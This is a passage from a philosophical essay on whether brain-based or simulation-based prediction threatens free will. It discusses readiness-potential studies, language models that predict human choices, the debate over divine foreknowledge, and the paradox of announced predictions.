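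The moment may still be predictable in principle. The fluctuations are random in the model because it is not meant to explain them, and they may have definite causes elsewhere in the brain. A faster simulation that included those causes could compute when the activity would cross the threshold, which cannot be predicted from the readiness potential alone.

### Choices that matter to the chooser

If noise determines the timing of a movement when people have no reason to prefer one moment to another, it should matter much less when they have reasons for their choice. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, tested this with 18 people who chose between pairs of charities. In some blocks of trials, the charity they picked could receive $1,000. In others, each charity would get $500 whichever key they pressed.

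The arbitrary key presses took about one second and followed the usual readiness potential. The real choices took more than twice as long, and the readiness potential before them was absent or much weaker. The build-up was significant in 14 of the 18 participants before arbitrary presses, but in only five before real choices. One statistical test was inconclusive about whether a small readiness potential remained before real choices, while a test with a different baseline gave moderate evidence that there was none.

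Maoz and colleagues extended Schurger's model to explain the difference. They suggest that in real choices, a separate part of the brain that weighs the value of each option reaches its threshold first and triggers the movement. The noisy activity under the electrode still drifts, but the movement does not depend on it, so averaging produces hardly any build-up.

*To jump or not to jump* provides an apparent counterexample. It recorded readiness potentials just before people made 192-metre bungee jumps, and they looked much like those before jumps from one metre. Such a jump is not a trivial act, but someone standing on the platform in a harness has usually decided to jump already. If they only have to pick the moment, Schurger's model would predict a readiness potential there too.

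The charity experiment also allows a simple prediction without brain data, based on ratings participants gave the charities before the main session. When the ratings of the two charities were far apart, people chose the one they had rated higher 99 per cent of the time, and when the ratings were similar they still did so 83 per cent of the time. For arbitrary presses, the figures were 54 and 49 per cent, which is about chance. People were most predictable when they had reasons for choosing, as one would expect from List's reply to premise 3. We may therefore learn little about the choices for which people deserve praise or blame from a method that works only on arbitrary movements.

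### Predicting people from what they have said and done

Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a large language model called Centaur on over ten million choices made by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur takes a description of an experiment and a person's choices so far, and gives a probability for each possible next choice. In nearly all the experiments, it predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on more accurately than the specialised models psychologists had built for those tasks.

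The main score measures how much probability a model gave to what people actually did. On a logarithmic scale where zero is perfect, Centaur averaged 0.44 and the specialised models 0.56. These scores correspond to geometric average probabilities for the actual choice of about 64 per cent and 57 per cent. The number of options varied between experiments, so there is no single figure for guessing to compare these with. Centaur's probabilities are very different from the exact physical chances that Aaronson's complete predictor would give, because they mainly reflect a lack of information about the person.

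Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each for *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The simulated people matched about 69 per cent of the real answers. When the real people took the same survey again two weeks later, they matched only about 81 per cent of their own earlier answers. The paper's headline accuracy of 85 per cent is the first figure divided by the second.

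Dividing by people's own consistency is reasonable if the aim is to describe someone's stable opinions, because no description of those could predict answers that change within two weeks. It is less suitable for the fast-simulation argument, because a simulation of the brain is supposed to predict what someone will say *this time*, including answers she would not repeat.

Other attempts to copy individuals have done worse. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Tianyi Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people with language models given detailed information about them. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answers and those of her "twin" averaged about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The detailed information helped the models predict how people would differ from one another,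 but did little to help them predict a given person's exact answer.

### What a simulation would add

Suppose Bob has until Friday to accept or refuse a job and has not yet made up his mind. A classifier like the one Maoz and colleagues used would need recordings of his brain from before many similar decisions, some made each way, and few people receive enough job offers to provide them. A language model could compare him with other people and use what he said in an interview, and it might make a good guess. Neither program would work through his deliberation, so neither would have to generate a new objection that he is going to think of on Thursday night.

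A step-by-step simulation would have to start from the state of Bob's brain and everything that would affect it before Friday, then go through the same stages as he does and reach the objection before him. It would not need examples of earlier job offers, and it could predict a decision unlike any he had made before. The simulation would require detailed measurements of a living brain that nobody can yet make, whereas the experimenters needed only a signal that tended to go with one choice rather than another.

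In the duel, when Schultze-Kraft's classifier detected a readiness potential half a second before a movement, it turned the light red, and the person usually stayed still. The classifier could not take into account how the light would affect her, but a simulation of her brain given the red light as an input could have computed that she would see it and stop.

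## Whether a correct prediction removes the alternative

Suppose the machine works. On Monday it finishes simulating Bob's week, prints "Bob will accept the job" on a slip of paper and drops the slip into a locked drawer. Nobody reads it, so Bob gets no chance to defy it. On Friday, after much thought, he accepts.

According to premise 3 of the fast-simulation argument, Bob could not have refused. The shortest argument for this is that the prediction was correct, and whatever someone correctly predicts must happen, so Bob had to accept.

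### Where the "must" belongs

The word "must" is ambiguous here. Let C mean that the machine correctly predicted that Bob would accept, and let A mean that he accepts. With □ for "necessarily", there are two things the second step could mean:

- □(C → A): necessarily, if the machine correctly predicted that Bob would accept, he accepts.
- C → □A: if the machine correctly predicted that Bob would accept, he necessarily accepts.

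If a simulation correctly predicts that Bob will do something, then he does it. This follows from the meaning of "correctly", and is just as true of a lucky guess. The argument that a correct prediction removes Bob's alternative needs the stronger claim that if his act is correctly predicted, it could not have failed to happen, and this is not obviously true.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will*, ordinary grammar encourages people to confuse the impossibility of a combination with the impossibility of one part of it. Suppose Diane planted only six rosebushes. She could have planted a dozen, though it is impossible that she planted both only six and eight or more. People naturally express that impossibility by saying that if she planted only six, she can't have planted eight or more, which sounds as though planting six made a larger number impossible.

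The entry finds the same mistake in a passage by the medieval philosopher Moses Maimonides, in which a man "is compelled to act" as God knew he would. It also applies the point to everyday knowledge. The author knows that his wife will order lemon pie at a certain restaurant and, having seen her shopping list, that she will come home with 60-watt light bulbs. Nobody forces her to do either, and his knowledge doesn't compel her, just as our learning that dinosaurs lived in South Dakota didn't force them to live there.

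This defeats the short argument, but the entry goes too far in concluding that the whole problem "evaporates" once we correct the error. In the entry's sense, an act is possible if describing it involves no contradiction, and by that standard it is possible for Bob to refuse the job while under a general anaesthetic. But premise 3 is about what Bob was *able* to do, and there is a better argument for it that does not rely on the fallacy.

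### The slip in the drawer

By Tuesday the slip is part of the past. Let S mean that the machine printed "accept" on Monday. The N of the consequence argument ("no one has, or ever had, any choice about") is too strong here, because the engineers could have left the machine switched off on Monday. So N will mean that nobody has any choice *from Tuesday on*. The argument then has two premises:

1. N S: nobody has any choice about the word on the slip.
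2. N (S → A): nobody has any choice about whether, if the word on the slip is "accept", Bob accepts.
3. So N A: nobody has any choice about whether Bob accepts.

The conclusion follows by the repaired rule Beta. The first premise is about what the machine printed, and seems as secure as any premise about the past. It would be less secure if S meant that the machine *correctly* printed "accept", because whether Monday's prediction was correct depends partly on what Bob does on Friday.

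The problem is the second premise. If Bob could have refused while the slip stayed as it was, his refusal would have made the slip wrong, so he had a choice about whether it was accurate. Anyone who thinks Bob could have refused in this way will therefore reject the second premise, and a defender of the argument needs an independent reason to accept that premise.

If the machine has never made a mistake, we have an excellent reason to believe that the slip is accurate, but not that Bob was unable to make it inaccurate. Lloyd's wife may never have been wrong about his order at Josie's either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004) makes the same point about someone who knows the date the university's classes will begin. Events could have proved her wrong, so her knowledge does not threaten anyone's freedom.

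Determinism would provide a reason to believe the second premise, through the consequence argument. But that argument applies directly to Bob's acceptance and doesn't depend on the slip. Someone who rejects the consequence argument, as Lewis did, can reject this defence of the second premise on the same grounds.

The other possible reason is a guarantee that the predictor is infallible. If it is impossible for the slip to read "accept" and for Bob to refuse, then nobody has a choice about whether both happen. Logic alone doesn't make this impossible, because a false sentence on a piece of paper is not a contradiction. A manufacturer's guarantee that the machine never errs could be good only if the laws of nature tied Bob's choice to the data the machine collected on Monday. This reason therefore also depends on determinism, at least for Bob and everything that reaches him during the week.

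### If Bob had refused

People who find the slip threatening often have a particular thought in mind. The machine is never wrong, so if Bob had been going to refuse, it would have known. That gives one of two answers to the question of what would have been in the drawer:

- If Bob had refused, the word on the slip would have been "refuse".
- If Bob had refused, the slip would have been wrong.

If Bob's refusal would have made the slip wrong, it would only have ended the machine's perfect record. It is more worrying if the slip would have correctly predicted his refusal, because then Bob could refuse only if the printer had printed something different on Monday, and on Friday he cannot change what it printed.

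Which answer is right depends on how we imagine the world in which Bob refuses. On Lewis's account, a small miracle shortly before the decision leads Bob to refuse. By then the slip has been in the drawer for days, so it still reads "accept" and is wrong. If we instead keep the laws and let the microscopic past differ, as in the revised version of List's view, Bob's brain was in a slightly different state on Monday, and a machine that measured that state would have printed "refuse".

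Even on this second way of imagining it, Bob would not have *caused* the slip to be different. His brain on Monday would have led both to the printing and, later, to his refusal. To conclude that he couldn't refuse, we need the further principle that nobody can do something if the past would have been different had they done it. Incompatibilists accept this principle and many compatibilists deny it, with or without a slip. But the slip does make the principle harder to deny, because it is fairly easy to accept that a few particles in Bob's brain would have been elsewhere, but harder to accept that a sheet of paper would have had a different word on it.

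Van Inwagen imagined God creating a monument from nothing in 1900, with an inscription saying that van Inwagen will tell a lie at 11:46 a.m. on 23 December 2006. God can neither be mistaken nor deceive anyone, so the inscription turns out to be true in every possible future. Van Inwagen concluded that his lie would not be free, and called such things "Freedom-Denying Prophetic Objects".

Pendergraft and Coates answer with a dilemma in *No (New) Troubles with Ockhamism*. If the monument's existence guarantees the lie, then its existence in 1900 is partly a fact about 2006, and is no longer obviously outside van Inwagen's control. If it does not guarantee the lie, he can tell the truth, and the inscription will have been false. The monument is then no more of a threat to his freedom than a friend who hires a skywriter a month beforehand to write the same words.

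Like the skywriting, the slip in the drawer guarantees nothing by itself. But a simulation allows a case that the dilemma does not cover, in which the slip, *together with the laws of nature and the conditions in which the machine ran*, guarantees Bob's acceptance. The slip is then an ordinary fact about Monday, yet Bob could make it wrong only if a law had been broken. Pendergraft and Coates had no need to consider this case because they were defending a view about God. Determinism makes the case threatening, and it is the one that matters for the fast-simulation argument.

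### What God believed about the telephone

The argument from the slip has the same form as a much older argument about God's foreknowledge. Boethius and Aquinas tried to answer that argument, and Nelson Pike's "Divine Omniscience and Voluntary Action" (1965) gave it its modern form. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, your telephone will ring at nine tomorrow morning and you will answer it. Yesterday God believed that you would, and nobody can now do anything about that belief. God's beliefs cannot be false, so necessarily, if God believed that you would answer, you will. It follows that nobody can do anything about your answering.

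Philosophers generally agree that this argument, or something close to it, is valid. It applies the necessity to the whole if-then statement, as it should, and so avoids confusing the two senses of "must". The premise that nobody has a choice about the prediction's accuracy is a serious problem in the case of the printed slip, but it is true by definition if the predictor is an infallible God. Critics have therefore concentrated on the other premise, about the past.

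William of Ockham suggested in the fourteenth century that some facts about the past are still up to us. His modern followers distinguish hard facts, which are entirely about the past, from soft facts, which are partly about the future. It is a hard fact that King John signed the Magna Carta in 1215. But the fact that he signed it 794 years before Barack Obama's inauguration is partly about January 2009, and on New Year's Day of that year someone might still have been able to prevent the inauguration. According to Ockhamists, God's past beliefs about what people will do are soft in the same way. If Jones is going to mow his lawn tomorrow, God has always believed that he will. But Jones is able not to mow it, and if he didn't, God would never have had that belief.

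Alvin Plantinga, who defended this reply in 1986, argued that Jones has the power to do something such that, if he did it, the past would have been different all along. He did not think that Jones can change the past, since there is only one past, and in it God believed that Jones would mow. Lewis's reply to the consequence argument relies on a similar distinction.

The main difficulty is explaining why God's beliefs are soft. An early proposal was that a fact is soft if it entails something about the future. But if Jack sat down yesterday, he will not sit down for the first time tomorrow, so this test makes his sitting, and every other fact, soft. Later definitions avoid such results but are more complicated. A belief that God held yesterday also seems as fully past as an explosion last week, and the Stanford entry says it is hard to avoid the conclusion that the Ockhamist reply is ad hoc.

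For the printed slip, the strengths of the two premises are reversed. The ink on the paper is about as hard a fact as there can be, so the Ockhamist reply is implausible. But Bob does not need that reply, because the ink would be the same if he refused and the slip turned out to be wrong. A defender of premise 3 could try to get the guarantee that God's foreknowledge provides by describing the slip as "a correct prediction". That description does guarantee Bob's acceptance, but the slip's being correct is a soft fact if anything is, since Bob could make the prediction incorrect by refusing.

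Another reply to Pike starts from the early Christian writer Origen's remark that God knows an event will happen because it is going to happen, not the other way around. Some philosophers infer that a past fact does not limit us if it depends on what we are about to do. The Stanford entry tests this idea with a bank teller who is about to press an alarm that sends its signal back in time. The police are already on their way, so it seems that she could refrain from pressing it only if something else, such as an electrical fault, had set off the alarm at the police station.

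Bob cannot use Origen's reply. The machine worked forward from the state of his brain on Monday, so the slip does not depend on his choice on Friday. A device that *saw* the future, which the Stanford entry calls a "time telescope", might depend on the choice, but it would probably require effects that come before their causes, which Lloyd's scenario does not require.

### The slip and the senses of "could"

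We can now apply the senses of "could have done otherwise" from the previous sections to Bob's case, assuming that determinism is true and that Bob has no compulsion to accept jobs.

| Sense of "Bob could have refused" | Is it true if determinism is? | What the secret slip changes |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: he refuses in a world with the same past and laws | No | Nothing, since he already lacked this ability |
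| Conditional: he would have refused if he had chosen to | Yes | Nothing |
| Dispositional: he is disposed to refuse offers when he tries to | Yes | Nothing |
| Nearby cases: he refuses in some very similar worlds | Yes, if the decision was close | Nothing |
| Planning: his deliberation found a way to refuse | Yes, if he considered refusing | Nothing |
| Agent-level: his psychological past is consistent with refusing | Yes, if his psychology left it open | Nothing, unless the slip counts as part of his surroundings |

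If determinism is false, Bob may also have had the strict ability to refuse. The machine could have correctly predicted that he would accept by calculating that this was very likely, even though refusing remained possible until he made up his mind.

In the sense based on nearby cases, the machine could help establish that Bob had an alternative. Nobody can rerun Bob's week, so the machine would be the best instrument for finding this out. Someone could use it to simulate the week a thousand times with small changes to the weather or his breakfast. If he refused the job in 300 of those runs, then in Taylor and Dennett's sense he could have refused it on Friday.

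The slip might make a difference only to the agent-level sense. List lets the microscopic details vary, but what the machine prints on the slip depends on some of them. If the slip counts as part of Bob's surroundings, which List holds fixed, and the machine could not have been wrong, then only one future is consistent with his situation. List's best answer is probably that a theory of human action should leave the slip out, because it has no use for a piece of paper in a locked drawer that nobody has read. That is reasonable, but it means that we can hold something fixed only if it could help to explain what Bob does, however large or visible it is.

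### What a machine adds to determinism

The correctness of the prediction does not remove an alternative in any of these senses. Todd (2022), in *Foreknowledge requires determinism*, reaches a similar result about God. He argues that if God infallibly knows what you will do, then something makes you unfree, most plausibly whatever deterministic causes have to exist for such knowledge to be possible. An incompatibilist therefore does not have to say that the knowledge itself constrains anyone. This is Todd's answer to opponents who objected that foreknowledge would have to be a mysterious constraint on freedom, since knowing about an act does not cause it.

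John Martin Fischer and Ryan Wasserman disagree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They see no reason why only causes could limit our freedom if, as Ginet held, it is only the freedom to add to the given past. But even if they are right, a past fact can limit Bob's freedom only by ruling out his refusal, and the slip alone does not rule it out.

Zagzebski (2025), in *The Incoherent Root of Theological Fatalism*, reduces the foreknowledge argument in stages to one that involves neither foreknowledge nor free will. She thinks the deeper problem is the idea that the past has a special kind of necessity, which she considers incoherent or at least confused. When people say there is no use crying over spilt milk, they may only mean that nothing we do now can cause the milk not to have been spilt. If so, the first premise of the slip argument should be that nobody can now cause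 the word on the slip to be different. Zagzebski thinks this causal version of the principle runs into the same problem.

Nobody yet knows whether the state of a brain and its surroundings fixes a person's choices days in advance. A machine that was right about many people, including those who found their decisions difficult, would be strong evidence that it does, but it could not settle the matter. If every choice had an undetermined one-in-a-thousand chance of going the other way, a machine that always predicted the likelier action would still have about a 37 per cent chance of being right a thousand times in a row.

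This also explains what is wrong with the stronger version of premise 3, which covers choices that a simulation *could* have predicted even if nobody ever builds one. If "could have predicted" means that someone could have computed the choice with certainty from the past and the laws, the choice is determined, and any threat to free will comes from that determinism. If it means only that someone could have made a forecast that turned out to be right, the premise applies to Lloyd's lunch too.

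### Envelopes and hashes

Aaronson thinks predictability matters to free will, so he rejects strong compatibilism, the view that free will could survive a working prediction machine. An omniscient God's knowledge of all our future choices would concern him only if it somehow appeared in the physical world and someone used it to predict us. He therefore distinguishes Pike's God, whose beliefs remain private, from a machine that prints its predictions.

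His sealed envelope is one way to prove that the predictor had the answer in advance, and cryptography offers another. On Monday, Alice adds a long random number to her prediction about Bob and passes both through a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters and is practically impossible to reverse. She publishes the string. After Bob has acted, she reveals the prediction and the number, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check that she has not changed them. Without the random number, Bob could learn the prediction early by computing the strings for "accept" and "refuse" and seeing which one matched.

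Such a test would prove that Alice had the right answer on Monday, but not that Bob was unable to make her answer wrong. If he had refused, the published string would have proved her mistaken just as well.

Aaronson grants that free will cannot simply be unpredictability, but he thinks the two are related roughly as consciousness is to intelligent behaviour. He replaces the question of whether people have free will with the question of how well anyone could predict them, just as Turing replaced "Can machines think?" with the question of whether a computer could pass for a person in conversation. Aaronson thinks a good replacement question captures part of what people wanted to know and is precise enough for science to make progress on it. If people turned out to be completely predictable, he finds it hard to see what more science could do to show that free will is an illusion.

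The replacement is precise, and on Aaronson's own view it captures something important. On that view, Bob's freedom depends on microfacts that nobody could have learned beforehand, so a machine that read everything relevant to his decision would show that he lacked this kind of freedom. The machine would not take that freedom away, because he lacks it whenever someone could have learned those facts, even if nobody ever builds the machine.

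Someone who doesn't share that picture has less reason to accept the replacement. Scientists could still learn much more about a completely predictable person, such as whether new information changes her decisions and whether she can resist an impulse when she has a good reason to. A judge deciding whether she was to blame would want to know these things and could not learn them from a perfect record of predictions.

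### Surprising the demon

Doyle (2022), in *Free Will, Temporal Asymmetry, and Computational Undecidability*, goes further and defines the ability to do otherwise as unpredictability. He starts from the puzzle that it seems sensible to ask whether you could have done otherwise yesterday, but unclear what "otherwise" refers to if you ask whether you can do otherwise tomorrow. It cannot mean something other than what you *will* do, because by definition you won't do that.

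Doyle concludes that asking whether someone could have done otherwise is the wrong question, because it looks backward and every choice is about the future. At the moment of choosing, a person can contradict only an expectation. Surprising another human being is too easy to count for much, so Doyle picks the strongest expectation imaginable, that of Laplace's demon. He replaces "Can I do otherwise?" with "Can I surprise Laplace's demon?"

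He thinks that we probably can, even in a deterministic world, because human beings have three features that produce undecidability in formal systems. They can take themselves as the object of their own reasoning, they have access to a potentially unlimited medium for computation, and they can negate a result. (The contrary decider in Lloyd's proof had all three.)

The puzzle about "otherwise" has an easier solution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody can change the future from what it will be, but people constantly change it from what it *might have been*, for instance by cutting down an apple tree that would otherwise have kept growing. We can also avoid the word by asking, before Friday, whether Bob is able to accept and whether he is able to refuse, without assuming that he will do either.

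Doyle considers a similar question, but thinks that the laws of nature make a future action possible if the demon cannot rule it out beforehand. This confuses what the laws allow with what someone can work out from them. Doyle explains undecidability by quoting a passage in which Charles Bennett says that the long-term behaviour of an undecidable system is "determined", although nobody can predict it even from complete knowledge of how the system began. If Bob were such a system, the past and the laws would still leave him only one course of action, even though the demon could not find out which. Being undecidable would not give him the strict ability to refuse. The objection to Azadi's proof also applies here, since Bob has to answer by Friday.

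The criterion also fits badly with the rest of Doyle's view. He argues that questions about the will belong at the scale of the whole person, and that looking for free will among molecules is a mistake, like concluding that an apple is not red because no single carbon atom in it is red. Yet his test for free will depends on what a being that tracks every particle would expect.

### The teetotaller at the restaurant

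List agrees with Doyle that we should study the will at the level of the person, but he draws the opposite conclusion about predictability. List dislikes alcoholic drinks and always orders something else at restaurants. His friends know this and can predict his order every time. He still faces a choice when he sits down, and could order wine. His order is predictable because he has a stable preference, acts on it, and has friends who understand it.

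The example is a good reply to Doyle, since it would be odd if people became less free as their reasons became clearer. Suppose the treasurer of a small charity is tempted to take money from the cash box in her first year but would never consider it by her tenth. An observer would find her easier and easier to predict. By Doyle's criterion, she could not do otherwise once the demon was certain she would leave the money alone, but most of us would say she had learned to use her freedom well.

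The example is weaker against Aaronson. List's friends know one thing about him, and he could surprise them tonight by ordering a beer. Aaronson accepts that people are predictable to this extent, but he worries about a machine that could predict everything they do. Such a machine would also matter somewhat to List, because he would give up his view if psychology alone always left people only one possible action.

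But List's example does show that we need to know what a prediction is based on. Suppose the machine predicted Bob's decision correctly from his blood sugar on Monday morning, and would have been right whatever salary the firm offered and whatever his family advised. Bob would have good reason to be disturbed, because his week of deliberation would have made no difference to what he did, and he would lack what List calls causal control. A simulation that predicted his acceptance by working through the salary, the advice and his doubts about moving house would give him no such reason, even if it was right just as often.

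## What happens when the agent is told the prediction

So far nobody has read the slip in the drawer. Now suppose the machine has to show Bob its prediction on Thursday, and Bob dislikes being predictable so much that he has resolved to do the opposite of what it predicts. If the slip reads "accept", he will refuse the job on Friday, and if it reads "refuse", he will accept. Whatever the machine prints will be wrong, even if determinism is true and the machine has perfect data and unlimited computing power. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability, and they call an agent like Bob counterpredictive.

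Rummens and Cuypers reduce the puzzle to three equations in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2009). Let P be the number the predictor prints and A the agent's act, with 0 for refusing and 1 for accepting.

- P = A. The predictor's task is to print the number that matches the act.
- A = not-P. The agent learns P and does the opposite.
- P = not-P. This follows from the other two, and neither 0 nor 1 satisfies it.

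None of this makes Bob's act undetermined. Suppose the machine prints 0 by default whenever it finds no solution. Then P = 0 and A = 1, so Bob reads "refuse" and accepts the job. The machine can compute this too. It could print "accept" on a second slip and put that slip in the locked drawer, and the prediction would be right. But if it showed Bob the second slip, he would refuse.

An external predictor avoids the problem because its prediction, P*, is not an event in Bob's world, so he cannot react to it. The equations are then P = 0, A = not-P and P* = A. They have three unknowns, and the solution is P* = 1. For an embedded predictor, the last equation becomes P = A, which leaves three equations for two unknowns. The laws and the initial state already fix both P and A, and nothing guarantees that they will match. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that determinism implies external predictability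 but not embedded predictability.

The paradox refutes the idea that a powerful enough machine could tell each of us what we are going to do. That idea often comes with the fast-simulation argument but is stronger than the argument's plain form, which the paradox leaves standing because it assumes the prediction stays secret until the agent has acted.

### Popper, MacKay and Scriven

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even in classical physics, a predictor could not fully predict its own future. One of his arguments was that a machine cannot completely describe its own activity of describing. Another used Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some questions undecided. Popper suggested that a computer could not predict whether it would later be able to answer a question of this kind about itself. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a computer built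 to answer every mathematical question with an error message would be easy to predict.

In 1960 Donald MacKay, who studied the brain, supposed that a person's brain is as mechanical as clockwork and that scientists can predict her choice by observing her brain without disturbing it. If she came to believe their prediction, her brain would no longer be in the state they had based it on. So the scientists may be right to believe the prediction even though she would not be wrong to reject it. They might allow for the effect of her belief and find a prediction that would come true if she accepted it. But its truth would then depend on her accepting it, so she still would not be wrong to reject it.

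MacKay concluded that a choice is "logically indeterminate" until the person makes it. This is plausible as a claim about what she has to believe while she deliberates. But this indeterminacy does not give her the strict ability to do otherwise, since the scientists' unread prediction still follows from the past and the laws of nature.

In 1965 Michael Scriven considered a case in which the prediction is not announced. His agent has the same data as the predictor and an equally good computer, so he can work out the prediction for himself and then defy it. Scriven thought this revealed an essential unpredictability in human behaviour, because the data must imply either a false prediction or none. Rummens and Cuypers find the mistake in this claim about what the data imply. In the default case, the data do imply that Bob will accept, although an embedded predictor cannot print that answer where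 Bob will learn of it.

### Who finishes first

David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed both the predictor and the agent could finish their calculations. To predict the agent, the predictor has to reproduce everything the agent computes and then do a little more, and the agent has to do the same with the predictor's calculations to defy the predictor. Either might have enough time for this, but they cannot both have enough.

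When both sides work in secret, a faster simulation has the advantage. Suppose the machine can perform a million steps before Friday and Bob's pocket computer only a thousand. Bob's computer runs out of time, so he accepts, as he always does when he has no answer. The machine has enough steps to simulate Bob's failed calculation and correctly predict that he will accept. If Bob's computer were the faster one, he would work out the prediction and refuse. I. J. Good also connected the puzzle with speed in "Free Will and Speed of Computation" (1971).

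Speed can also matter if the machine can change an announced prediction. It displays 0, computes that Bob will respond with 1, changes the display to 1, computes that he will now respond with 0, and so on until he acts. A fast enough machine can always be right by making its last change too late for Bob to react. Rummens and Cuypers think this hardly deserves to be called prediction. Some of the computer's successes in Schultze-Kraft's duel were of this kind, because the light turned red too late for people to stop.

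They therefore require the predictor to give its prediction at a set time, early enough for the agent to respond. Speed then doesn't matter, because Bob only has to read the slip, not simulate anything, and even a faster machine could not solve an equation that has no solution.

More knowledge would not help the predictor either. According to Rummens and Cuypers, Alvin Goldman wrongly attributed the failure to something the predictor does not know. Goldman also described a "book of life", a complete and true account of a man's life that he reads without falsifying it. Rummens and Cuypers accept that such a book could exist in some deterministic world. But the man would still have to fulfil each passage after reading it, and determinism does not ensure that he would.

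### Knowing that nothing is missing

An agent does not need a mind to defy predictions. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that flashes a red light if someone enters the prediction "green" and a green light if someone enters "red". Newton's laws are deterministic, and they plainly allow a person to build such a box. Ismael argues that determinism does not make it possible for a being inside the universe to predict the box from the past and the laws, because no part of the world can hold the total state that fixes the future.

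In a Newtonian universe, even a complete list of past events does not imply what will happen next. Another universe with the same laws could contain every event on the list and also an extra body whose gravity changes the result. To derive the future, the predictor must also know that the list is complete, which it cannot infer from the listed events alone.

Relativity makes the difficulty more concrete, because some events that help determine what will happen here in one second are too far away for their light to have arrived yet, as with the starlight in the example of Mary. Ismael adds that under relativity there is no objective sense in which those events have "already" happened. But Bob can no more influence these events than he can influence the remote past, so this does not give him the strict ability to do otherwise.

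The missing information also can't explain why the box defeats every announced prediction, since an unnoticed body might upset a forecast about the box only once in a very long time. The other half of Ismael's explanation accounts for this. You can easily predict the box if somebody else is going to enter the prediction, but if you have to enter your own, any inference from your data to the flash must go through what you enter. Your prediction helps cause what the box does, and the box is wired to make that prediction false.

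### A guess that cannot be right

Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, objects that the predictor does not need to know that its list is complete. It could guess that it is, and be right. If it then calculated correctly from the true laws, its prediction should be true, yet the box would falsify it.

Dorst illustrates how strange this is with two colleagues. Avi has an educated guess about the laws of nature and the state of the universe at some past time. Trey, who envies her, plans to build a two-light box, calculate what her guess implies it will do, and enter the result. If he does this correctly, her guess must be wrong. So the more likely Trey is to go through with his plan, the less confident Avi should be in her guess. Dorst asks how Trey's plans could bear on the distant past and the laws of nature.

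Dorst's answer is Humeanism about laws, the view that laws summarize everything that ever happens and do not make it happen. The laws therefore depend partly on events still to come. Entering a prediction into the box is one of those events, and the setup ensures that any prediction entered will make the laws different from the ones it was based on. Dorst had to add that the future does not yet exist, since otherwise the complete summary would already exist and could be guessed. This is a serious drawback, because it is hard to reconcile with relativity.

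Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, think the puzzle needs no special explanation. Nobody can correctly predict that you will have eggs for breakfast if hearing the prediction will lead you to choose not to have them. A correct prediction that you then defy is incoherent whether or not determinism is true. Dorst accepts that this is logically impossible but still wants to know why, just as mathematicians prefer a proof that explains a theorem to one that only establishes it.

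The calculation itself may offer a simpler explanation. In *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, Syrakos (2024) imagines a computer in a sealed room with a row of falling dominoes. The computer has to simulate everything in the room, including itself, and predict whether the last domino will fall. It indicates its prediction by moving a block into one of two slots. The block holds the domino up in the "will fall" slot and lets it drop in the "will stand" slot.

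The simulation runs until it reaches the moment when the computer will move the block. To continue, it needs the final prediction, which it has not yet computed. If it uses "the domino will fall" as a trial prediction, the simulated block holds the domino up. If it then switches to "the domino will stand", the simulated domino falls, and the simulation alternates between the two answers forever.

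Trey has the same problem. His entry will affect the box, so a correct calculation has to include it, but the entry depends on the result he is still trying to compute. If he leaves himself out, he calculates a different situation from the one he is in. Avi's guess about the laws may therefore be right. Trey still cannot both complete a correct calculation and enter its result, and we can explain that without appealing to Humean laws or an unreal future.

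### Predicting oneself

Syrakos also argues that a computer cannot completely predict itself, even if nobody asks it to defy the prediction. Suppose it could simulate itself at twice real speed. After ten seconds, it would hold a full description of its state at twenty seconds. But at twenty seconds it would hold a full description of its state at forty, so the first description would have to contain the second, the second a third, and so on without end. A finite memory could not hold them all. The argument does not apply to rough predictions of oneself, such as Bob's expectation that he will sleep badly on Thursday night.

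Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, holds that self-prediction is the source of the whole paradox. As soon as the predictor's output affects Bob, the two of them form one system, and the predictor has to predict itself. To make the point about people, Takács adapts MacKay's argument to an agent called Peter, whose computer monitors his own brain and displays what he will decide:

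- The laws L and Peter's brain state S imply the decision P.
- When Peter reads P, his brain enters a new state S′.
- L and S′ may imply a different decision, P′.

Takács concludes that Peter can never predict his own decision with certainty. But the third step is only that the decision *may* be different. If Peter was going to order paella and reads that he will, he may still order it. Reading the prediction would then have changed his brain without changing his decision, and a computer that had allowed for his reading the screen could have predicted this.

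Takács also defends Victor Gijsbers, who compares the paradox to the halting problem. According to Takács, Gijsbers argues that the paradox needs neither an announcement nor an embedded predictor, because a system like the contrary decider in Lloyd's proof would defeat even a disembodied predictor. Rummens replied that this was a formal construction with no bearing on physical agents.

Rummens's reply is too sweeping, since Scriven's agent could be a physical computer, but time limits weaken the comparison. Suppose a box has to flash at noon and spends the morning running the external predictor's procedure. The procedure includes a simulation of the box, so the box cannot finish it by noon and falls back on some default. An external predictor has no deadline, so it can follow the whole morning's computation, see which default the box uses, and predict correctly.

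### Forecasts that come true in public

Whether a public prediction can be correct depends on how the agent would respond to it. If Bob has two options and hears one of two predictions, there are four ways he could respond:

| If the slip reads "refuse", Bob will | If the slip reads "accept", Bob will | Correct slips |
|---|---|---|
| refuse | refuse | "refuse" |
| accept | accept | "accept" |
| refuse | accept | either |
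| accept | refuse | none |

The machine could simulate Bob's week twice, once with each slip, and find out which row he is in. The last row is the only one in which neither slip would be correct. Rummens and Cuypers describe the third row, where Bob obeys whatever he reads, and suggest that solvable cases of this kind are exceptional. That seems too pessimistic, since three of the four rows have a solution and most people would not let spite decide whether they take a job.

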